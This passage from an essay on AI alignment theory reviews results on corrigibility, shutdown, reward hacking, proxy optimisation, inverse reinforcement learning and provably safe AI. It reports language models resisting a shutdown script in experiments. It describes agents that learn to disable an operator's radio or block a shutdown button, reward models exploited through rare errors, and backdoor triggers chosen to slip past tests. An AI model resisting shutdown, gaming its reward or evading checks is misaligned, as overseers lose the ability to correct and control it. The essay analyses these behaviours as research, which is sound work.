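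- Q-learning uses the estimate for the best next action, whatever the robot does next.
- Sarsa uses the estimate for the action that the robot actually takes next.

With γ set to 1, Q-learning gives going to the yard a value of 1 point, because the best action there is to load the truck. The forced returns don't lower this estimate, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa averages over loading and returning, gives going out a value of about half a point, and learns to stay indoors. If the robot could disconnect the operator's radio at a penalty of 0.2 points and then work without interruption, Sarsa would value that plan at 0.8 points and learn to do it. Q-learning would also value it at 0.8, but would still prefer going out without touching the radio. Sarsa can be fixed by updating with the action that the robot's own policy would have chosen, instead of the one the operator imposed.

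Q-learning qualifies only if the robot keeps trying every action, which means the operator can't interrupt so consistently that the robot never learns what loading a truck is worth. The robot must also record an interruption as a change in its own action. If the operator instead cuts the power after the robot has started loading, the robot records that loading earned nothing. Its estimate for loading then falls to about half a point, and it learns to stay indoors even with Q-learning.

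This definition of interruption leaves out much of what people mean by correction. The operator may be calling the robot in because trucks keep hitting it, but a safely interruptible robot learns nothing from being called in, so it goes out again the next day. The theorem is useful for stopping an experiment without distorting what the agent learns. It doesn't cover an agent that plans using a detailed model of the world, including the operator.

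### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which agents interfere with their shutdown button, without assuming that they maximise expected utility. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. A lottery is a probability distribution over the agent's possible histories. The first theorem assumes six things:

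- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which others are available.
- It predicts what it will do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, if everything else is the same.
- It doesn't care if probability shifts between two prospects it finds equally good.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
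- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers what happens if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause one. The main step of the proof is that the three actions differ only in the probabilities they give to the two prospects, so by the last assumption the agent picks the action that makes its preferred prospect most likely.

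An agent could escape the theorem by having no preference about the button. The second theorem shows that this is rare if preferences are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one, and always prefer more facts in a life of a given length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one, it must prefer three in a long life to three in a short one. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

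Manipulating the button usually takes time or energy, which might deter an agent. The third theorem shows that patience weakens this deterrent. Suppose an agent likes finding five facts today and five tomorrow at least as much as finding five today and then shutting down. Suppose it is also patient enough to give up one fact today for three more tomorrow. It then prefers four today and eight tomorrow to five today and shutdown, so it will sacrifice a fact to keep running. If it prefers shutdown instead, a similar argument shows that it will make a sacrifice to bring shutdown about. Thornley concludes that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the button, even though patience makes agents useful.

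Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that people in this model affect only the probability of a button press and never ask the agent to stop. If they did ask, an agent that cared about them might conclude that continuing would be catastrophic, and prefer to shut down. It might also care whether it had defied a request, which would violate the third assumption on the list. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to.

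Thornley considered training agents to dislike manipulating the shutdown button, but he doubts that anyone could check whether the dislike was general and strong enough. Thorstad replies that such training is necessary only if the agent would otherwise cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop, and that the theorems don't establish this. He is right, but a plea changes the agent's mind only if the agent cares about people or trusts their judgement, and a wrong prior can defeat that trust, as in the off-switch game.

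Experiments so far do not settle the matter. In one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When told to allow shutdown, o3 resisted in 2 percent of runs, GPT-5 in none and Grok 4 in 72 percent. A team at Google DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply, so much of the resistance may have come from conflicting instructions. The task was also harmless, so the results don't show how a model would behave if it had a strong reason to continue.

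### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley's own proposal gives up completeness. A person may have no preference between a job in Rome and one in Oslo, and still have none after the Oslo employer adds $100 to the salary, even though she prefers the better-paid Oslo job to the original one. She isn't indifferent between the original jobs, because if she were, the extra $100 would make her prefer Oslo. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent. The agent can care a great deal about what it achieves before a given shutdown time, but it never prefers a longer life to a shorter one, or the reverse, however much more it would achieve in one of them.

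"Lacks a preference" is defined behaviourally here, as choosing at random between the two options. Thornley argues that POST, together with some other conditions, leads the agent to maximise expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lifespans. Suppose an agent will find four facts if someone shuts it down early and ten if nobody does, and each is equally likely. It can block the shutdown button, which means finding one fact fewer in either case but raises the chance of a long life to 90 percent. An ordinary maximiser blocks the button, because it then expects 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 facts instead of seven. The POST agent compares three facts with four in a short life and nine with ten in a long one. It does not block the button, because blocking is worse in both cases.

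A common worry is that a series of trades can leave an agent with incomplete preferences paying for something it could have had for free, and that this might lead the agent to complete its preferences. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but an engineer only needs it to be possible.

To train such agents, developers lower the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses lives of the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. Choosing the length at random then becomes the best policy. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues achieved nearly the best possible scores with this method in small grid worlds, where agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. He objects that these agents can forfeit large rewards. An agent that can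 collect one coin in a short game or a thousand in a long one will still choose the length at random. The researchers' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares the agent only with others whose games have the same length.

The loss is hard to separate from the benefit, because an agent that would give something up to live longer when a thousand coins are at stake would do the same to block its shutdown button for those coins. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the intended condition is that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lifespans. Whether this condition is worth the loss depends on how likely untrained agents are to resist shutdown, which Thorstad and Thornley disagree about.

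POST also covers only part of corrigibility. Thornley sets aside whether the agent repairs its safety measures, accepts modification, and passes these properties on to the agents it builds. The proofs take the time of shutdown as given, but an AI might have copies running on several servers. If someone turns off one copy, it is unclear whether the agent's life has ended, and the answer determines which lives the agent treats as equally long.

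### Ordered utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims a more complete solution. He first shows that an agent maximising a single reward cannot be corrigible in every environment if it can shut down or rewrite its own reward, and if its reward treats some catastrophes as good. His alternative adds up five utilities with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅:

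1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the agent expects a set of other goals to be achievable.
5. Task performance: between −B and B.

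Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game the best policy waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and then does the task as well as it can. The agent does this even if the human is irrational. This improves on the original game, where the robot deferred only to people it considered competent. The proof depends on making the weights differ enough. Suppose they are 100, 50, 20, 10 and 1, and B is 1. An agent that acts without approval loses 200 points on deference and can gain at most 50 + 40 + 10 + 2 = 102 on everything else, so it always waits.

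Deference follows almost directly from the definition, because waiting for approval earns the most points. The result is therefore only as good as the definitions of the five utilities. For a language model, Nayebi suggests measuring deference by the probability the model gives to a token that ends its output, and truthfulness by checking facts against retrieved documents. A model could score well on both and still mislead its overseer by carefully selecting true statements. Soares and colleagues had similarly warned against penalties for deception, because an agent that gains by misleading people will look for methods that the definition of deception misses.

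An agent can also be corrigible without being beneficial, as Nayebi proves. To show that his agent benefits people on average, he assumes that the overseer switches it off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown. This assumption is demanding for an overseer who has to approve every step.

Another theorem allows for errors in learning and planning. In the one-round game, the probability of a violation is at most C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where ε_ctrl is how far the agent falls short of the best policy and ε_model is the largest error in its learned utility. C is the sum of 1/Δ₁, 1/Δ₂ and 1/Δ₃, where each Δ is a safety margin that depends on the weights. With the weights above, C is about 0.38 if every irreversible action has an impact penalty of at least 0.5. For this bound to be under 1 percent, the combined error must be less than one ten-thousandth of the range of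 the utility. The paper's abstract describes the errors as mean squared errors, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. A model that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong in the rare situation where the agent would gain by violating a rule.

The extension to many rounds covers only agents that care very little about anything beyond the present step, whereas Thornley's third theorem suggests that patient agents are the main concern. It requires every safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the total of the weights, with α₅ multiplied by B in that total. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, and the total is more than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. With the example's weights, it must be below about 0.008. The bound on violations is also weak, because it multiplies the errors by a factor that grows with the number of rounds and exceeds 400 million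 over ten rounds, even with γ close to 1/9.

Two further guarantees for many rounds promise very little:

- Nayebi represents the gradual loss of human control by a meter that runs from 0 to 1. For 100 rounds without a violation, the theorem implies only that the meter passes 0.9 with a probability of at most 99.6 percent.
- The guarantee that people benefit requires the expected task utility to be at least B after every safe history. Since B is also the maximum, the condition holds only if the agent always achieves a perfect score, and even then the permitted error is zero.

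Successors are corrigible in this model because the action that creates them copies the five utilities. If an attacker could replace those utilities, someone would have to inspect the altered agent. Nayebi uses the halting problem to show that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. But he argues that the question becomes tractable over a limited number of steps, and that a quick randomised check can separate agents with no chance of a violation from the rest.

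This last claim is doubtful as stated. An agent might break the rules only when a long series of random coin flips happens to solve a particular logic puzzle. Sampling its behaviour would almost never reveal the violation, and a quick check that worked for all such agents could determine whether any given puzzle of this kind has a solution. Computer scientists widely believe that no quick method can do this. Testing for a limited time can show that violations are probably rare under the tested conditions, but an attacker who altered the agent could choose a trigger that the tests are unlikely to hit.

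## Defining what people want: theorems on reward and preference

The off-switch game assumes that the human has a utility function, and Nayebi's corrigible agent needs a number for how well it has done its task. Any theorem that an AI is friendly needs a stand-in like these for what people want, because a proof can only be about defined terms. In reinforcement learning the stand-in is usually a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the agent maximises. Researchers have proved theorems about how good a proxy must be, and about whether anyone could work out what people want by watching them.

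### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies by their returns. Let J₁(π) be the total true reward that a policy π can expect, and J₂(π) the total proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is unhackable if a change of policy that increases the proxy return never lowers the true return.

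Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because any policy that scores higher on it cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which offsets the lost point if the robot skips the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because a robot that cleans just the attic scores higher on it than one that cleans the other two rooms, even though the owner gets one point instead of two.

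The proxy is no longer unhackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores zero on the proxy and gives the owner one clean room. If it instead flips a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and doing nothing on tails, its average proxy score rises to half a point, but the owner gets only half a clean room on average.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state. Each weight is the number of times the policy is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The return is therefore linear in these visit counts. For the cleaning robot, the visit counts are its chances of cleaning each room. If a robot may or may not clean each of the three rooms, raising its chance of cleaning the attic by 0.1 and lowering its chance of cleaning the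 kitchen by 0.2 increases the proxy return by 0.1 and reduces the true return by 0.1.

A harmful change of this kind exists unless one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, or one of them is the same for every policy. Over all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy therefore either ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or doesn't distinguish between policies at all, unless the true reward is itself indifferent between them. (The paper's abstract mentions only constant rewards, but the theorem also allows proxies with an identical ranking.)

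Considering only some of the policies helps surprisingly little. The theorem applies to any set that contains a policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Examples include the set of all policies whose proxy return is within a given distance of the best, and the set of all policies that choose one action in each state at least 99 percent of the time.

For a finite set of policies, however, such as all the deterministic ones, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently first tie. The resulting proxy no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies'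 visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of just two policies, for example, always lie on one line, and a proxy that doesn't make the two tie must either agree with the true reward or reverse it. The corrected theorem is still of little practical help, because the construction starts from the true reward, which the designers don't have.

The definition is also very strict, since a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no training process would come across it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change instead of washing the dishes. It would do badly on a dishwashing proxy, so training is unlikely to produce it, but they acknowledge that this is no cause for concern. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a better one would separate reasonable proxies from reward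 functions unrelated to the true one. The theorem rules out guarantees that rest on an imperfect proxy alone, but not guarantees that also limit which policies the agent can adopt or how hard it optimises.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much damage an incomplete proxy can do. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes. People's utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from rising at once. The robot maximizes a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

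For example, let the true value be √a + √b + √c and the proxy be √a + √b, where the three attributes share a budget of 12 and none can fall below zero. At the starting point (4, 4, 4), the true value is 6 and the proxy is 4. The robot then splits c's share equally between a and b, ending at (6, 6, 0). This raises the proxy to 4.90 but lowers the true value to the same number.

The robot may seem helpful at first. If the world starts at (1, 1, 10), the true value is 5.16. As the robot moves resources evenly from c to a and b, the true value rises to 6 at (4, 4, 4), then falls to 4.90. Someone who tested the robot only during the first half of this process would conclude that the proxy works.

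Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could raise the proxy by taking a little more from that attribute. This need not be a disaster. In the example, the loss is limited because c can't go below zero.

Their main theorem gives the conditions for an unlimited loss. It assumes that, for every level *u*, the feasible states worth at least *u* form a compact set, meaning here one that is bounded and includes its edges. Loosely, any change to the world becomes impossible or undesirable if taken far enough. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true value down to *u* or lower, however low *u* is, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it the robot can maximise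 some incomplete proxy in a way that keeps bringing the true value back up to a fixed level, however far the omitted attributes can fall.

The loss can grow without limit if, for example, each attribute *x* contributes −e^(−*x*) to the true value and can go negative, like a bank balance. Each unit of an attribute then adds less value than the one before, so each further unit lost does more harm. At (4, 4, 4) the true value is about −0.05. If c can fall to −3, the robot brings the true value down to about −20, and if c can fall to −10, to about −22,000. The theorem does not apply if the true value is a + b + c, because moving resources from c to a then leaves the true value unchanged and the incomplete proxy does no harm.

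The condition is fairly plausible, because many things people care about have diminishing returns. The assumption that the robot optimises without limit is more doubtful for present systems. The theorem also sets no time by which the loss must occur.

The paper also proves that two changes to the setting can help. If the robot can leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are, every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. But this is difficult when there are many omitted attributes and nobody has listed them. The second change is to have a person keep updating the proxy. At (1, 1, 10), a little more of a or b is worth about three times as much as a little more of c, so she tells the robot to increase a and b. At (4, 4, 4), a little more of any of them is worth the same, and she turns the robot off.

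This second guarantee assumes that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she can step in. It also assumes that she knows what every attribute is currently worth, including those outside the proxy, and that the robot doesn't interfere with her updates. This last assumption brings back the problem of corrigibility.

### Rare errors and the penalty for drifting

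Developers of language models know that their proxies are imperfect, and try to limit how far a model can gain from the errors during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgements of responses and then train the language model to score highly on it. They usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the original, or base, model.

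*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty fails depends on how rare very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows.

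Suppose the base model gives a response whose reward is *t* points too high with probability 1/*t*². A trained model could give the response with a 1,000-point error once in every 100 replies, which raises the average reward by 10 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead gave a response with a million-point error once in every 100,000 replies, the average would rise by the same amount, but the divergence would be about 0.00015. A model can therefore reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL penalty, while its responses are on average no more useful than before.

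If the probability is instead e^(−*t*), which makes the distribution light-tailed, the divergence is about 10 in both cases, so rarer errors no longer produce the same gain with less divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the expected true utility of the best policy grows without bound as developers relax the penalty.

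They also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The scores for 30,000 random token sequences and for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked mostly light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1 percent of its replies would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the Llama model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse errors.

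The negative theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Strictly, it also never applies to a real reward model, because a model with a limited input length has a highest possible score. Kwa and colleagues reply that a distribution can be heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to large enough values. Developers could cap the reward, but a cap can misstate the goal. A stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

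The positive theorem also has a weak point, since it assumes that the error and the true utility are independent, and they probably are not. Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that heavy optimisation against small reward models lowers true utility, which the theorem rules out when errors are independent and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the results differ because the error and the true utility are dependent in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why this kind of training has worked as well as it has.

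### Rewards that reach the agent corrupted

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats a badly written reward function, a faulty sensor and an agent that seizes control of its reward as versions of one problem. It adds a corruption function to the Markov decision process. This function turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

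If rewards can be corrupted in any way whatsoever, no agent can do well in every world. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let regret be how much less true reward an agent earns than the best policy for its world. Every world has a mirror image in which a state worth *r* is worth 1 − *r*, and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so if it earns 80 in one, it earns 20 in the other. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. The robot can't tell whether the shower reading or the reward for baking cakes is false.

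Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that only two states are corrupt, that the agent can go to any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. They construct a set of such worlds in which an agent may still do almost as badly as possible, even if it knows about the corruption and tries to infer the true reward. After visiting every state, the agent stays in the one that seems best, which may be one of the two corrupt ones. With 100 states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.99 points per step.

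The agent has this difficulty because it learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to contradict the reading in the shower. Stories or a supervisor's evaluations could tell it about states it isn't in. If observations are corrupted in at most *q* states, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can observe from more than 2*q* states, by majority vote. With one corrupt state, three are enough. One is enough if the agent knows that observations made there are not corrupted.

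Majority voting suits faulty sensors, because the fault depends on where the agent is. It doesn't help if all the evidence has the same bias, which could happen if the supervisor always makes the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues suggest analysing human irrationality under different assumptions.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do, so designers don't have to write one by hand. Since people make systematic mistakes, the system must also work out how they turn preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a system cannot infer both from behaviour alone. They represent a person's way of deciding, including all biases, as a planner *p*, a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. If the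 person follows the policy π, any pair (*p*, R) with *p*(R) = π fits the evidence perfectly.

Consider someone who eats cake every evening. At least three explanations fit everything she does:

- She is perfectly rational, and her reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. She always does what she likes least, and she hates cake.
- She has no preferences at all, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

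More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the system has a complete description of what she would do in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are also behaviour.

Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. If a planner and a reward fit the person's behavior, running the planner on the reward gives the person's policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code are enough to build each of the three explanations above from the policy, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

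A related result is more worrying for an AI that acts on what it infers. Suppose we reverse the sign of the correct reward and add an instruction to the correct planner to reverse it back before deciding. The behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer, but an AI that maximised the reversed reward would give people the opposite of what they want. If the extra instruction takes ten bits, a standard simplicity prior makes the reversed pair about a thousand times less likely than the correct pair. However, nothing guarantees that the wrong pair has the longer program, and further observation cannot change the odds.

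These results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, in which simple operations have short programs. Only someone who already knew the correct pair could design a language that gives it a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the three degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answers. They argue that an accurate account of human bias contains a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational. The conjecture is plausible but unproved, and the sign-reversal result doesn't depend on it.

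Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give the best reply, which is that nobody has to start with so few assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and when they are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would suffice to infer what people want.

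If we assume only that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, we can rule out the anti-rational explanation, the one without preferences and the one with the reversed reward. This assumption doesn't rule out the explanation that makes every action deliberate, so the system also needs a rule about what counts as a mistake, perhaps that people's later regrets usually indicate one. Many existing methods assume that people choose better options more often and otherwise err at random. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this too strong, because a mistake that someone makes repeatedly then looks like a preference.

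The reply seems right as a plan for building useful systems. But in a proof of friendliness, each added assumption becomes an axiom that we cannot confirm by observing people.

### Combining what different people want

An AI that affects many people also needs a way to weigh their interests against each other. The best-known obstacle is Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few reasonable conditions. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks Arrow's conditions may not apply to AI systems, for instance because an AI might be able to compare the strength of different people's preferences. He relies instead on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about which populations are better than others.

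The simplest of these starts from a population in which everyone has an excellent life, at a welfare level of, say, 100. Four principles, each attractive on its own, lead to a contradiction:

- It is not worse to raise everyone to 101 and add many people whose lives are just worth living, at level 1.
- If enough people join, it is at least as good for everyone to be equal at level 2, since that removes a great inequality.
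- It is better still if all these people are at level 3.
- Some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, including one at level 3.

The first three principles imply that the huge population at level 3 is better than the original one, and the fourth implies that it is not. So no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy all four. This is also true of a complete ranking learned from people.

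Eckersley proposes that AI systems should treat some comparisons as undecided. He proves that if comparisons would otherwise form a cycle, at least two of them must be undecided, because the others would settle a single undecided one by transitivity. His proposal resembles Thornley's use of incomplete preferences, but his reason for it is moral uncertainty. The proposal leaves open what the system should do when it reaches an undecided comparison. It could do nothing, ask a person or choose at random, but Eckersley finds none of these ideal.

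Many philosophers respond to the contradiction by rejecting one of the principles. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagree so much about it. However, the theorem affects only systems that have to rank populations of different sizes, so a cleaning robot could probably ignore it. Eckersley argues that the affected systems already include some that allocate medical care, since their decisions affect how long people live and whether they have children.

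Even without a contradiction, it may take too long to tell a machine what people want. Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models people and AI systems as agents that communicate until they approximately agree about a set of tasks. They can reach agreement with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, but if their computing power is limited, the amount of communication can grow exponentially with the size of the task space, the number of tasks and the number of agents. Unlimited computing power doesn't always help, because the task space may itself be exponentially large. For example, a task that depends on 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations.

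Nayebi also proves that if agents must agree on exponentially many separate tasks, no method can avoid an exponential overhead, even if all the agents start with the same beliefs. Like the undecidability results, this lower bound concerns a very general demand. People rarely need agreement on every conceivable task, and agreement on one task often settles many similar ones. The result is a good reason to limit the number of things on which a system must match human judgement.

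### The right reward with the wrong world model

Even with the exact reward function, a designer would still need a world model to predict which policy earns the most reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory of hackable rewards to world models. It keeps the reward fixed and calls a pair of world models exploitable if one policy is better than another under the first model but worse under the second. Suppose a delivery robot's model gives the bridge a 95 percent chance of an on-time delivery and the tunnel 90 percent. If the bridge's true figure is 80 percent and the tunnel's is correct, better planning makes the robot more certain to choose the bridge, which is the worse route.

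The proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because returns are linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of moving between states. The 2026 paper instead compares how a policy's returns under two models change when the policy changes slightly. If some small change raises one return and lowers the other, there are two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. For large policy sets, the paper reaches much the same conclusion as Skalse and colleagues, that exploitation is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks policies exactly as the real world does or gives them all the same value.

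For finite sets of policies, a safe but imperfect proxy reward exists under mild conditions, but the paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim about world models. It proves a weaker guarantee, which tolerates some error and holds only if the agent doesn't plan too far ahead, because small errors accumulate over a long plan, as small risks do over many self-modifications.

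## Safety bounds that depend on a model of the world

Errors in a world model can also undermine a proof of safety. This problem is central to guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches in which every guarantee is relative to an explicit model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture. Its co-authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

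Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The group wants developers of dangerous systems to provide a quantitative guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of a serious accident. The guarantee comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier calculates how well the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit.

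In the formal version, the world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ takes a policy π and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues say that, ideally, the public would deliberate about how much risk to permit.

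If a certificate covers the whole policy, as the proof by induction for the cart does, engineers can check it once, before deployment. Alternatively, an untrusted AI could propose each move of the cart, and a gatekeeper could allow the move only with a proof that it does not lead to cell 10. This works even if nobody understands the AI, but the AI must wait for the gatekeeper before every action.

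### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways to build each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table shows a selection.

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | Level 1: a trained black-box simulator | Level 3: probabilistic causal models, fully audited by experts | Level 4: models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
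| Safety specification (levels 0 to 7) | Level 1: the opinions of a pool of human judges | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Level 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | Level 1: improvised tests | Level 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | Level 9: a proven upper limit on the probability of failure |

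Level 5, the top level for world models, uses no world model because the specification must hold in every possible world. That is feasible for a property such as "the program never outputs this password", which concerns only the program's output. Ruling out harm to people requires a model that connects outputs to their consequences.

A high level in one component can't make up for a low level in another. For example, a level 9 verifier with a level 1 world model would give a rigorous limit on how often people come to harm in a simulator, but not in the real world.

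### The case that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro went further in *Provably safe systems*. They argued that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Their argument has four steps:

1. An AGI's computations are dangerous to people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world.
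2. If no proof of a system's safety exists, a malicious AGI will very probably find a vulnerability and exploit it.
3. However intelligent an AGI becomes, it cannot prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible.
4. Machines that could do serious damage should therefore refuse to act without a proof that the action meets a formal specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro would put this into practice with proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1998. Each program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. "Provably compliant hardware" would check the proofs and run only programs that pass. Terrorists might want an AGI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. Under this scheme, the processors would not run an uncertified AGI, the DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof of safety, and the drones would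 not take off.

The second step is too strong as a general claim, because a system can be safe even if no one has proved it. The program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture may well be an example. But when the attacker is much more capable than the people who tested the system, it's reasonable to worry about whatever they failed to prove.

The third step is true of theorems, but "provably impossible" always means impossible according to some model. If an AGI greased the track, the cart could slide past cell 8 even though the proof that it stops there would still be valid. The argument also depends on makers of powerful hardware worldwide adopting the same standard, since an AGI could otherwise run on a machine that doesn't require a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the standard to the approval a drug company needs before it can sell a new medicine.

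### How model error enters the guarantee

A short calculation shows how much depends on the world model. Suppose a verifier has proved that, in the model, the probability of harm over T steps is at most ε. Reality differs from the model, but only slightly: in any situation, and for any action, the model's probability for any event at the next step is within δ of the true probability. Statisticians call the largest such difference the total variation distance. Then:

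probability of real harm ≤ ε + Tδ.

To see why, imagine running the model and reality side by side, with the same AI and the same starting point.

- Because their probabilities differ by at most δ, one can match up the random outcomes so that the two runs agree at each step with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The probability that they come apart at some point during T steps is therefore at most Tδ.
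- If they never come apart, harm occurs in reality only if it occurs in the model, and the probability of that is at most ε.

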